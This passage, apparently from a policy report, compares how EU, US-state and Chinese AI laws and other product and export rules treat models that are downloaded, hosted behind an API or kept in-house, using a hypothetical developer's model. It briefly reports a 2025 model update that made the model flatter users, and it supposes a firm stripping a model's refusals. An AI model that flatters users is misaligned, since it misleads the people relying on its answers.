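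Cursor would easily have passed that test with Composer 2. By Robinson's account, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base, or nine times the Commission's limit. A small firm that downloads M-1 and trains away its refusals would probably use a tiny fraction of the original computing, far below the limit. Yet removing the refusals could plausibly change the model's risk greatly, so the computing guide seems a poor match for the broader test here.

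A customer might also fine-tune M-1 through Marlow's API without holding the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. Marlow controls the weights in this case, so that factor favors treating Marlow as the modifier.

Marlow has more room to avoid the EU rules by choosing where it first supplies the model than by choosing how. Suppose it licenses M-1 to an American company, which builds the model into a product and sells that product in France. The Commission would treat Marlow as the provider unless Marlow had clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, in which case the American company would become the provider. One of the two companies owes the duties either way, but the American company may know much less about how Marlow trained the model.

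### Why publishing the weights can reduce EU duties

Under the GPL, a company that distributes copies of a program has more duties than one that only hosts it. The AI Act can instead impose fewer duties on a developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence than on one that keeps them private.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, such as M-1. But suppose Marlow, based outside the EU, has also trained a smaller model, M-0, with 10^24 operations.

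| Duty | M-0 behind an API | M-0 under a qualifying open-source licence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Yes | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Yes | No |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

According to the Act's recitals, the exemption exists because publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information already provides a high level of transparency. The last two duties remain because the weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

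This reasoning only partly supports the exemption. The technical documentation that Marlow no longer has to keep for regulators includes the training and testing process and evaluation results, none of which an outsider can read from the weights. Exempting a foreign developer from appointing a representative has no obvious connection with transparency. The exemption makes more sense as a way to encourage open development, which the recitals also give as a reason.

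The licence has to allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Apache 2.0 should meet this condition. Meta's Llama 4 licence should fail it, because the guidelines disqualify any licence that requires further licensing above a certain number of users. Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence probably fails too, since it requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. OpenRAIL-M is harder to classify. The guidelines allow proportionate, safety-oriented limits on use, but it isn't clear that all thirteen of BigScience's restrictions would qualify.

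Copyleft is compatible with the exemption, because the guidelines allow a term "triggered when the model is distributed" that requires the distributor to use the same licence. They don't address network clauses like section 13 of the Affero GPL, so a developer that attached one to its weights could not be sure of keeping the exemption.

The developer also may not charge for access to the model. The Commission counts it as monetisation if a provider hosts a model only on its own site and charges users or shows them paid advertisements. A developer can offer optional paid services alongside free weights, so Marlow could publish M-0, sell API access to customers who don't want to run it themselves, and still use the exemption.

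### What changed in 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, only on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

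The EU amended the Act a few days before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and took effect three days later. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, by 12 or 16 months. It also added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the ban as taking effect in December 2026.

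The amendment kept the triggers for general-purpose models. A reference page, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, and the duties for these models had by then applied for almost a year. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still covers any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

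### California: one trigger in training, another in deployment

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, attaches most of its duties to the company and only one important duty to the release of a model. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Computing that the developer intends to use counts toward this total, so Marlow became a frontier developer when it began to train M-1, before it had decided how to offer the model.

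Marlow is also a "large frontier developer", because it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework and regularly summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Smaller frontier developers don't have these duties, but all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Marlow's duties apply whether it sells M-1, publishes it or keeps it in-house.

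The duty that depends on release is to publish a transparency report, which a developer must do before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. To "deploy" a model is to make it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying", or for combining with other software. Since "use" alone is enough, the definition covers an API as well as a download. It excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so Marlow can send M-1 to outside testers without first publishing a report.

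SB 53 does not define "third party", which could matter when companies in the same group share a model. Rosen's Open Software License and BigScience's OpenRAIL-M both treat companies under common control as insiders. SB 53 defines "affiliate" but uses the term only to add up revenue. If Marlow let its parent company's engineers use M-1, it could argue that it had not deployed the model, and the law's text does not settle whether that is correct.

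SB 53 is also unclear about those who modify existing models. It counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. Read alone, this provision could make the small firm that removes M-1's refusals the developer of a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use, which suggests that only the firm's own training counts. On that more natural reading, the law doesn't cover the firm, however dangerous its version is.

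The fixed threshold of 10^26 operations may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. A training threshold is hard for outsiders to verify because they often have to estimate how much computing a developer used.

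### New York from January 2027

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking SB 53, with a few important differences. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers had no duties under it at the start of December 2026.

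The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California, New York defines a frontier developer by whether it has trained a model above a threshold of 10^26 operations. The word "operating" may give the act a wider territorial reach than a law limited to releases would have. If Marlow trained M-1 in Texas and ran it for its own staff in a New York office, the model could be operating in the state even though Marlow had not offered it to anyone else.

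The amendment also changed how the act identifies the largest developers, who owe the heaviest duties. The earlier version identified them by their use of computing, but the final one uses the same $500 million revenue test as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The details may develop further, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules under the act.

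A revenue test makes a developer's duties depend again on how it deploys its models. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model as large as M-1 and keep it for its own researchers. It would be a frontier developer, but with nothing to sell it might have too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer. California would then not require it to publish the framework or provide the summaries of risk from internal use. The duty specific to internal use therefore applies only to companies with substantial revenue, which AI developers usually earn by letting outsiders use their models. A test based on spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would cover this start-up.

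### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

Federal law can pre-empt (override) state law, and both state laws have faced that threat since before RAISE was signed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order could lead to lawsuits but could not repeal a state statute.

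Congress could do that, and members of both chambers have drafted bills. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block models it considers unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

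Neither draft appears to have become law, and no court appears to have struck down SB 53 or RAISE, so federal pre-emption has not changed the triggers in either act so far. If federal law overrode part of SB 53, the rest would stand, because the act gives way only "to the extent that it is preempted". A federal statute on incident reporting, for instance, might leave California's whistleblower rules in place. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, so a developer could follow only the federal rules even if Congress did not override California's.

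### China: services offered to the public

China's rule comes closest to reversing the GPL's trigger, because it covers people who run a service and largely leaves out those who only distribute the model. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. The definition of a provider expressly includes companies that offer such a service through an API.

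The measures have no training threshold, so they cover a chatbot based on a small model as well as one based on M-1. Providers have duties about content, training data and labelling. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

A separate clause excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Marlow's own staff could use M-1 there without triggering the measures. A bank that ran a licensed copy only for its employees would probably be excluded too. It is less clear whether the measures cover an API sold only to businesses, because the definition of a provider mentions APIs but the measures apply only to services offered to the public.

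Publishing weights also seems to fall outside the measures, because a developer that posts a file for download is not generating content for anyone. If another company downloads M-1 and builds a public chatbot on it, that company is the provider. Most large Chinese developers, including Moonshot, still have duties under the measures because they run public services of their own. But a developer that only published weights could avoid the measures, however powerful its model was.

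### The six modes compared

The table assumes that Marlow offers M-1 in every jurisdiction covered. The column on developer duties lists those imposed by SB 53 and RAISE whether or not the company releases a model.

| Deployment mode | EU: placed on the market? | California: deployed? | California, and New York from 2027: developer duties? | China: service to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not, until someone runs a public service on them |
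| Licensed copy on a customer's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the customer serves the public |
| API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the public can use it |
| Marlow's own chat application | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another company's cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the public can use it, though the provider may be the cloud company |
| Staff use only | Uncertain | No | Yes | No |

None of the four laws makes all its duties depend on the transfer of a copy. The EU's duties apply mainly when a model is made available commercially in any form, and China's when it is offered as a public service. California and New York place most of their duties on the developer, and California also requires a report when outsiders first get access. A company that moved M-1 from downloads to an API would shed no duties under EU or California law, and it would probably take on new ones in China.

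The developer trigger also works better for M-1 Mini, the distilled version that Marlow might sell while keeping M-1 for its staff. In the EU, M-1 Mini would fall below the systemic-risk threshold, and the regulator's authority over M-1 would be uncertain. In California, Marlow would still have the duties of a large frontier developer because it trained M-1, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for M-1 Mini, the only model the public could use.

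Triggers based on availability have another weakness when a developer serves a model first and publishes it later. Suppose Marlow offers M-1 through its API for a year and then releases the weights. The EU's trigger is the *first* making available, so the release does not place M-1 on the market again. This matters little in the EU, because Marlow must assess M-1's systemic risks throughout the model's life, including before key decisions about it. California, however, requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and M-1 would be neither. Marlow's framework would have to describe how it reviews risks before deploying a model, but nothing clearly requires a second report. The only public summary of M-1's risks could then be one written when the model ran behind Marlow's filters, although anyone could now run it without them.

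## How have other laws treated products supplied as services?

Legislators in other fields faced the service gap before anyone wrote an AI law. Rules on product liability, product security, medical tests and exports all began by covering things that one party supplies to another, but companies can often provide much the same benefit without handing anything over.

| Field | Old trigger | What escaped it | Attempted fix | Position in early December 2026 |
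|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Supplying a defective movable object | Arguably, software | Count software as a product, however supplied | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| EU product security | Placing a product on the market | The servers behind the product | Cover servers that the product needs | Law passed; most duties start in December 2027 |
| US medical tests | Selling a device, such as a test kit | Tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself | Treat the laboratory as a manufacturer | A court set the rule aside in March 2025 |
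| US chip exports | Sending a chip to a restricted buyer | Renting out chips in a data centre | Require a licence for chips that serve such renters | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### Liability for software in any form

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even when nobody was careless. That law defined a product as a movable thing, which left it unclear whether software counted. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it and adds software to the definition. Recital 13 states that software is a product "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", including when it is stored on a device, reached through the cloud or supplied as a service. These are examples of a general rule, so new ways of supplying software should be covered too, whereas the first Affero licence tied its duty to HTTP.

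An injured user could therefore sue Marlow over M-1 whether they had downloaded the model or used the API. Marlow might reply that the directive does not apply to "services as such", a phrase in recital 17 that is in tension with recital 13. The two recitals most likely mean that a program is a product even when its owner runs it, while something like an internet connection is not. A digital service also counts as a component of a product if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer controls it. One of recital 17's examples is live traffic data for a navigation system.

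Marlow would have a better argument about information, which the directive does not treat as a product. If M-1 told a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, Marlow could compare the answer to a mistake in an e-book. The user would say the defect was in the software that produced the answer, and the directive's text doesn't settle which of them is right.

The directive is stricter on companies that keep control of their products. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from software within its control, including an update. Suppose Marlow updated M-1 on its API, the new version began to encourage self-harm, and a user suffered a medically recognised psychological injury. Marlow could not defend itself by showing that the version it first launched was safe. But if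 another company downloaded M-1, substantially modified it outside Marlow's control and offered the modified version, that company would count as its manufacturer. Hosting a model can therefore carry more liability than publishing it, whereas the GPL places more obligations on companies that distribute software than on those that only host it.

The directive may cover even use by a company's own staff. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and a company can be liable when it first uses a product commercially, even if it never placed the product on the market. If Marlow's staff let M-1 operate a robot in a French warehouse and the robot injured a visitor, Marlow might have to pay compensation even though no outsider had used the model.

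The directive gives an injured person a way to obtain evidence from the company that runs a server, whereas section 13 of the Affero GPL gives nobody the right to inspect one. If the claimant shows a plausible case, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to trade secret protections. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link to the harm, if the claimant shows that either is likely but the technology makes full proof excessively difficult.

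These powers help only after someone has been harmed. The directive lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it does not require a company to test or describe its product in advance. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for countries to write the directive into national law, so no court has yet applied the new definition to a hosted product.

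### Security rules for the servers behind a product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. A product such as a smart door lock may depend on its maker's servers, so a rule that covered only what the customer receives would miss part of the product. The act therefore also covers "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed the software for it, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it.

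In an example close to Marlow's chat application, the act covers the service behind an API when a mobile app needs that API and the app's manufacturer developed it. Whether the act covers M-1 may therefore depend on how users reach it, even if the model and servers are identical. If Marlow offers M-1 through a phone app, the act should cover the part of its service that the app needs. If Marlow offers M-1 only through a website, there is no product for the service to support, and the act would probably not apply. The act would also not treat M-1 as part of another company's app that calls Marlow's API, because that company did not design M-1.

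Companies have to work out which remote services count as part of a product. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) advises them to assess whether each remote part is necessary to the product's intended function or only an ancillary cloud feature. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, asked the EU in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) to explicitly exclude general-purpose cloud services unless their provider had designed them specifically for the manufacturer. The definition already suggests this exclusion, but making it explicit would give certainty to manufacturers that rent ordinary cloud storage.

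The drafters deliberately left most standalone online services out of the Cyber Resilience Act. Recital 12 explains that another EU law, the NIS2 directive, already applies to cloud computing, including software supplied as a service. NIS2 requires companies to manage the security risks of their organisation, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act concerns the security of particular products. This division is sensible if NIS2 covers what the Act leaves out, but NIS2 generally applies only to cloud providers that are medium-sized or larger. A small firm that ran a modified M-1 on a website might therefore fall outside both laws.

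### Laboratory tests and the meaning of "device"

An American laboratory can sell a diagnostic test as a kit, or it can keep the test and have doctors send in samples. Then it supplies only results, much as Marlow's API supplies only answers. US regulators use the term "laboratory-developed test" for a test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Examples include genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening.

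The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, maintained for decades that laboratory-developed tests were devices but chose not to enforce its device rules against them, according to the Congressional Research Service. As the tests grew more complex, legislators proposed the VALID Act. It would have created a new category, "in vitro clinical tests", and placed laboratory-developed tests under FDA oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026). Congress left the proposal out of a 2022 law, and the FDA then tried to get a similar result under the existing statute.

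In May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. It planned to phase in its medical device requirements for laboratories over about four years, beginning with requirements such as reporting adverse events. Laboratories and professional bodies sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas set the 2024 rule aside.

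The court began with the statute's definition of a device, which lists instruments, apparatus, implements, machines, contrivances, implants and reagents, followed by any "similar or related article". The court held that the listed words all describe physical objects, so the general phrase could cover only other physical objects, not a testing service. A "manufacturer", in ordinary speech, also makes objects. And the statute regulates devices introduced into interstate commerce, which the court took to mean kits that companies distribute, not work that a laboratory does at a doctor's request.

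The FDA had argued that a laboratory test is a system of instruments and reagents, which are physical. The dispute was over whether the agency was regulating this equipment or the act of using it. The court concluded that it was regulating the use, and found support in a separate statute, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which Congress had passed to govern laboratories and their work. The legislative history of CLIA's 1988 version did not mention any role for the FDA.

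A US agency that tried to regulate M-1's API under an old statute about devices or goods would invite the same objection, and it would not even have a physical component, such as a reagent, to point to. The ruling does not prevent Congress from passing a new statute that expressly covers services. The court said that Congress can regulate laboratory services and had already done so through CLIA. The decision shows the risk of stretching an old term to cover a service, especially after the legislature has declined to pass a clearer law.

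The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it deleted the ten words. Its notice, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), estimates that losing the rule saves about $1.4 billion a year but forgoes benefits worth about $3.7 billion. The ranges around these figures overlap, and the estimates leave out any effect on innovation, so the rule might have cost more than it was worth. By the agency's central estimates, though, the benefits lost because this definition failed exceed the savings.

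CLIA still requires laboratories to be certified and to show several times a year that they can test accurately. A May 2026 bill, H.R. 8890, introduced by Representative Neal Dunn (MLO, *Laboratory-developed tests…continued*), would build on those requirements. According to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026), the bill would confirm that laboratory-developed tests are not devices, but require laboratories to meet a standard of validity, submit information about their tests to a central database and report errors. If Congress passed it, laboratories would have some duties like those the FDA wanted, but under a law written for services.

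### Renting chips instead of buying them

US export controls restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a cloud provider. Renting gives a company much of what the controls were meant to deny it, because it can still train its own models.

Legislators have proposed several fixes. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the export control statute. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. In June, two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Department of Commerce about suspected misuse.

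The department then acted without waiting for either bill. On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls. The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

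AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access as treating remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

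The duty therefore depends on how a data centre uses a physical object that the department already controls. The FDA had to argue that a service was a device, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not have to call renting a chip a sale. The bureau's rule should therefore be harder to challenge on the grounds the laboratories used against the FDA's, though no court appears to have considered it.

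The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to data centres abroad. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the affected customers. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That suggests companies take the rule seriously, but a few weeks of delayed deals can't show whether Chinese developers have lost computing power or found it elsewhere.

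A customer of Marlow's API would be a harder case. A Chinese company that sends requests to M-1 receives answers that take computing power to produce, but it cannot use the chips to train its own model. Whether Marlow is providing it with "significant" computing power could depend on how the bureau interprets the phrase.

### Leaving remote use out on purpose

China has proposed the opposite treatment for its own AI models. On 16 October 2026, it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would control deployment of a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or an API. If Marlow were a Chinese company and M-1 were on the list, it would probably need permission to install the model on a customer's servers in Germany, but could answer the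 same customer's requests from servers in China without it. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

This exclusion is almost certainly deliberate, because the draft expressly addresses remote access. It also fits the purpose of an export control. A foreign customer who receives only the model's answers cannot take the model apart or keep using it after the owner withdraws it, while the Chinese developer can still earn money abroad. The commerce ministry has said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

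The American rule and the Chinese draft treat remote use differently, but they could both follow from the same concern about what the foreign user gains. Someone who rents a chip can do nearly everything its owner can, while someone who uses a model through an API never gets the weights. Unlike the draft, China's Interim Measures cover public APIs and largely leave out published weights. The Chinese government has reason to use opposite triggers, because it wants the Measures to control what chatbots tell the public and the draft to control who holds the technology.

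The draft's exclusion of APIs has a weakness, even judged by the draft's own aims. An overseas customer could train another model to imitate a restricted model's answers, giving it some of the same abilities even though the restricted model's weights never left China.

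## Which transparency duties work for a model that outsiders cannot download?

Someone who downloads M-1 can retest the same copy at any time, and can find its number of weights and its architecture (how its layers of computation fit together) in the files. But the files don't show what data Marlow used, how much computing the training took, which safety tests Marlow ran or what has gone wrong for other users. Marlow's API itself gives customers none of this information, and they can't be sure that it will still run the same model the day after they test it.

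Developers who publish a model's weights often disclose little about its training data or safety testing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Among the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a model card (a page that describes the model) and 376 had fields about safety. Many of the safety sections only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without saying how anyone had tested it or what failures they saw. The most downloaded models were no better documented than the others.

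### What the Transparency Index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a rough comparison of open-weight and closed developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third and latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 about the resources used to build a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. Each company's score is for its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then respond.

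| Open-weight flagship | Score | Closed flagship | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Anthropic | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Google | 41 |
| Meta | 31 | Amazon | 39 |
| Alibaba | 26 | OpenAI | 35 |
| | | Mistral | 18 |
| | | Midjourney | 14 |
| | | xAI | 14 |
| **Mean** | **50** | **Mean** | **35** |
| **Median** | **32** | **Median** | **37** |

Open-weight developers have a higher mean score than closed ones, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The median open-weight developer scored slightly lower than the median closed one. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know about a model's risks before they build on it. All three wrote their own reports, and such reports scored about twice as high on average as those the researchers compiled. A sample of 13 companies is too small to separate these effects from the effect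 of publishing weights.

The scores on particular topics are more informative. On basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, every open-weight developer earned at least 75% of the points, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. On risks, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60%, DeepSeek and Meta each earned 20%, and Alibaba earned nothing. Only IBM, which publishes its weights, and Writer, which doesn't, disclosed how much computation the final training run took. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good result came from memorising the answers.

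Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The drop overstates how much companies changed, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some stopped disclosing information they had given before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Voluntary disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for a legal duty, even when companies have shown they can provide the information.

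### What the EU and California require

Current law requires Marlow to produce several documents about M-1, for different readers.

| Document | Who gets it | Does the deployment mode matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office, on request | Not once the model is on the market |
| EU documentation for builders | Companies building the model into their own AI systems | Yes: users of Marlow's chat application don't receive it |
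| EU summary of training content | The public | Not once the model is on the market |
| California safety framework | The public | No |
| California transparency report | The public | The contents are the same for downloads and hosting, but staff use requires no report |

The European Commission says the technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing and energy use. It contains much of what the weights leave out, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has to ask for it. Companies building on the model get separate documentation without a request to the AI Office, as IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* explains. Its contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, include the number of weights, the maximum size of inputs and the type and origin of the training data. A business that reaches M-1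 only through an API should therefore learn facts that closed developers often keep from the public.

This arrangement is harder to run when another company's cloud offers M-1, because Marlow may not know who is building on it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, deals with this by requiring signatories to publish contact details that companies building on their models can use. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) reproduces the text, which also gives signatories 14 days to answer most requests for further information. By the end of 2025, seven of the thirteen companies in the Index had signed the whole code.

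The public summary of training content is the duty best suited to a model that nobody can download. It describes training that has already happened, so it is equally useful whether Marlow publishes the weights or hosts the model, and nobody could learn the same information from the weights or the API. It also covers the area where companies scored lowest on the Index, earning on average only 15% of the points for describing properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise scores in the next edition.

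California requires more disclosure about safety and less about how the developer built the model. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must explain how Marlow decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures the weights. Marlow must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

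SB 53's transparency report must include basic facts, such as M-1's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Because Marlow is a large developer, it must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report doesn't have to state the model's size, its training data or the amount of computing used. Someone with the weights could find out the size anyway, but an API user could not.

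### Changes without a new release

Marlow can change a hosted M-1 without announcing it. It can train the weights further, or store them less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. It can rewrite the system instructions, which the host adds to every user's request, or adjust the filters that block certain requests and answers. It can also send some requests to a different model. Mozilla notes that the benchmark scores it cites for two hosted models, Fable 5 and Sol, are for "deployed systems with fallbacks", so they measure a whole service rather than one set of weights.

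Any of these changes can alter the answers users get. Marlow may have good reasons for them, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But a researcher who repeats a test a month later and gets a different result can't tell whether the model changed, the filters changed or the first result was a fluke.

SB 53 covers only some of these changes. Marlow must publish a new transparency report if it deploys a "substantially modified version" of M-1, but Marlow decides what counts as substantial and describes in its own framework how it does so. It is also unclear whether instructions and filters count as part of the model. The law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include them, but it defines a *frontier* model by the amount of computing used to train it, which suggests the trained weights alone.

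Suppose Marlow removes a filter that stops M-1 from answering questions about making dangerous viruses. The weights haven't changed, so Marlow could argue that it owes no new report. Marlow must follow its published framework, so if it promised this filter there, it would have to keep the filter or publish an amendment with its reasons. But if it promised only "appropriate safeguards", the public might never learn that the filter was removed.

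The wording of an earlier California law on generative AI fits hosted products better. According to the California Legislature's summary, developers' duties apply before each public release of "a substantial modification to a generative artificial intelligence system or service". The filters are part of the service even if they are not part of the model, though a small change to them might not count as substantial.

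The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to update their documentation for new versions of a model and to keep the old documentation until ten years after the model reached the market. The documentation form includes a unique identifier for the model and a list of its public versions, as Dastra's *Model Documentation Form* shows. An investigator could use these records to work out which version was running when something went wrong, but the public can't unless the developer chooses to publish them. The list of information for companies building on the model doesn't expressly mention system instructions or filters.

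### Describing the version that people are using

Section 13 of the Affero GPL handles updates more strictly, because the source offered must be that of "your version". If Tern changes its blogging platform on Tuesday, it must offer the updated source, even for a small change, because the licence has no test of whether a modification is substantial. California's report, by contrast, can still describe M-1 as it was on launch day.

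An AI law could require Marlow to keep its public information up to date in the same way, without making it publish the weights. The simplest requirement would be a version identifier, shown in the application and returned with every API response. It should change whenever the weights, their precision, the system instructions or the filters change. Otherwise, Marlow could keep the same version number while changing most of what determines the answers. Users couldn't verify the identifier, just as Truth Social's users couldn't verify that the published code was running on its servers. But a false identifier would be a specific misstatement, and a regulator could check for it in Marlow's internal records.

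A change log would explain what each new identifier means. This should be easy for developers to accept, since every company in the Index already earned the point for publishing a change log. That point doesn't show whether the log is complete, and only seven companies disclosed a protocol for naming and retiring versions. A useful entry might record that Marlow relaxed its filter for medical questions on 3 March and repeated certain safety tests afterwards. Marlow would not need to publish the filter's exact rules, which could help people get around it.

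Marlow should also have to give notice before it withdraws a hosted model, because outsiders can't repeat their earlier tests once the model is gone. Amazon told the Index in 2024 that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan text models and give them time to move. In 2025, it said it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models, though its Bedrock service labelled each model with its life-cycle stage. A notice period would need an exception for emergencies, so that Marlow could stop serving a model it had found to be dangerous. The duty matters much less for downloadable weights because people who already have copies can keep them.

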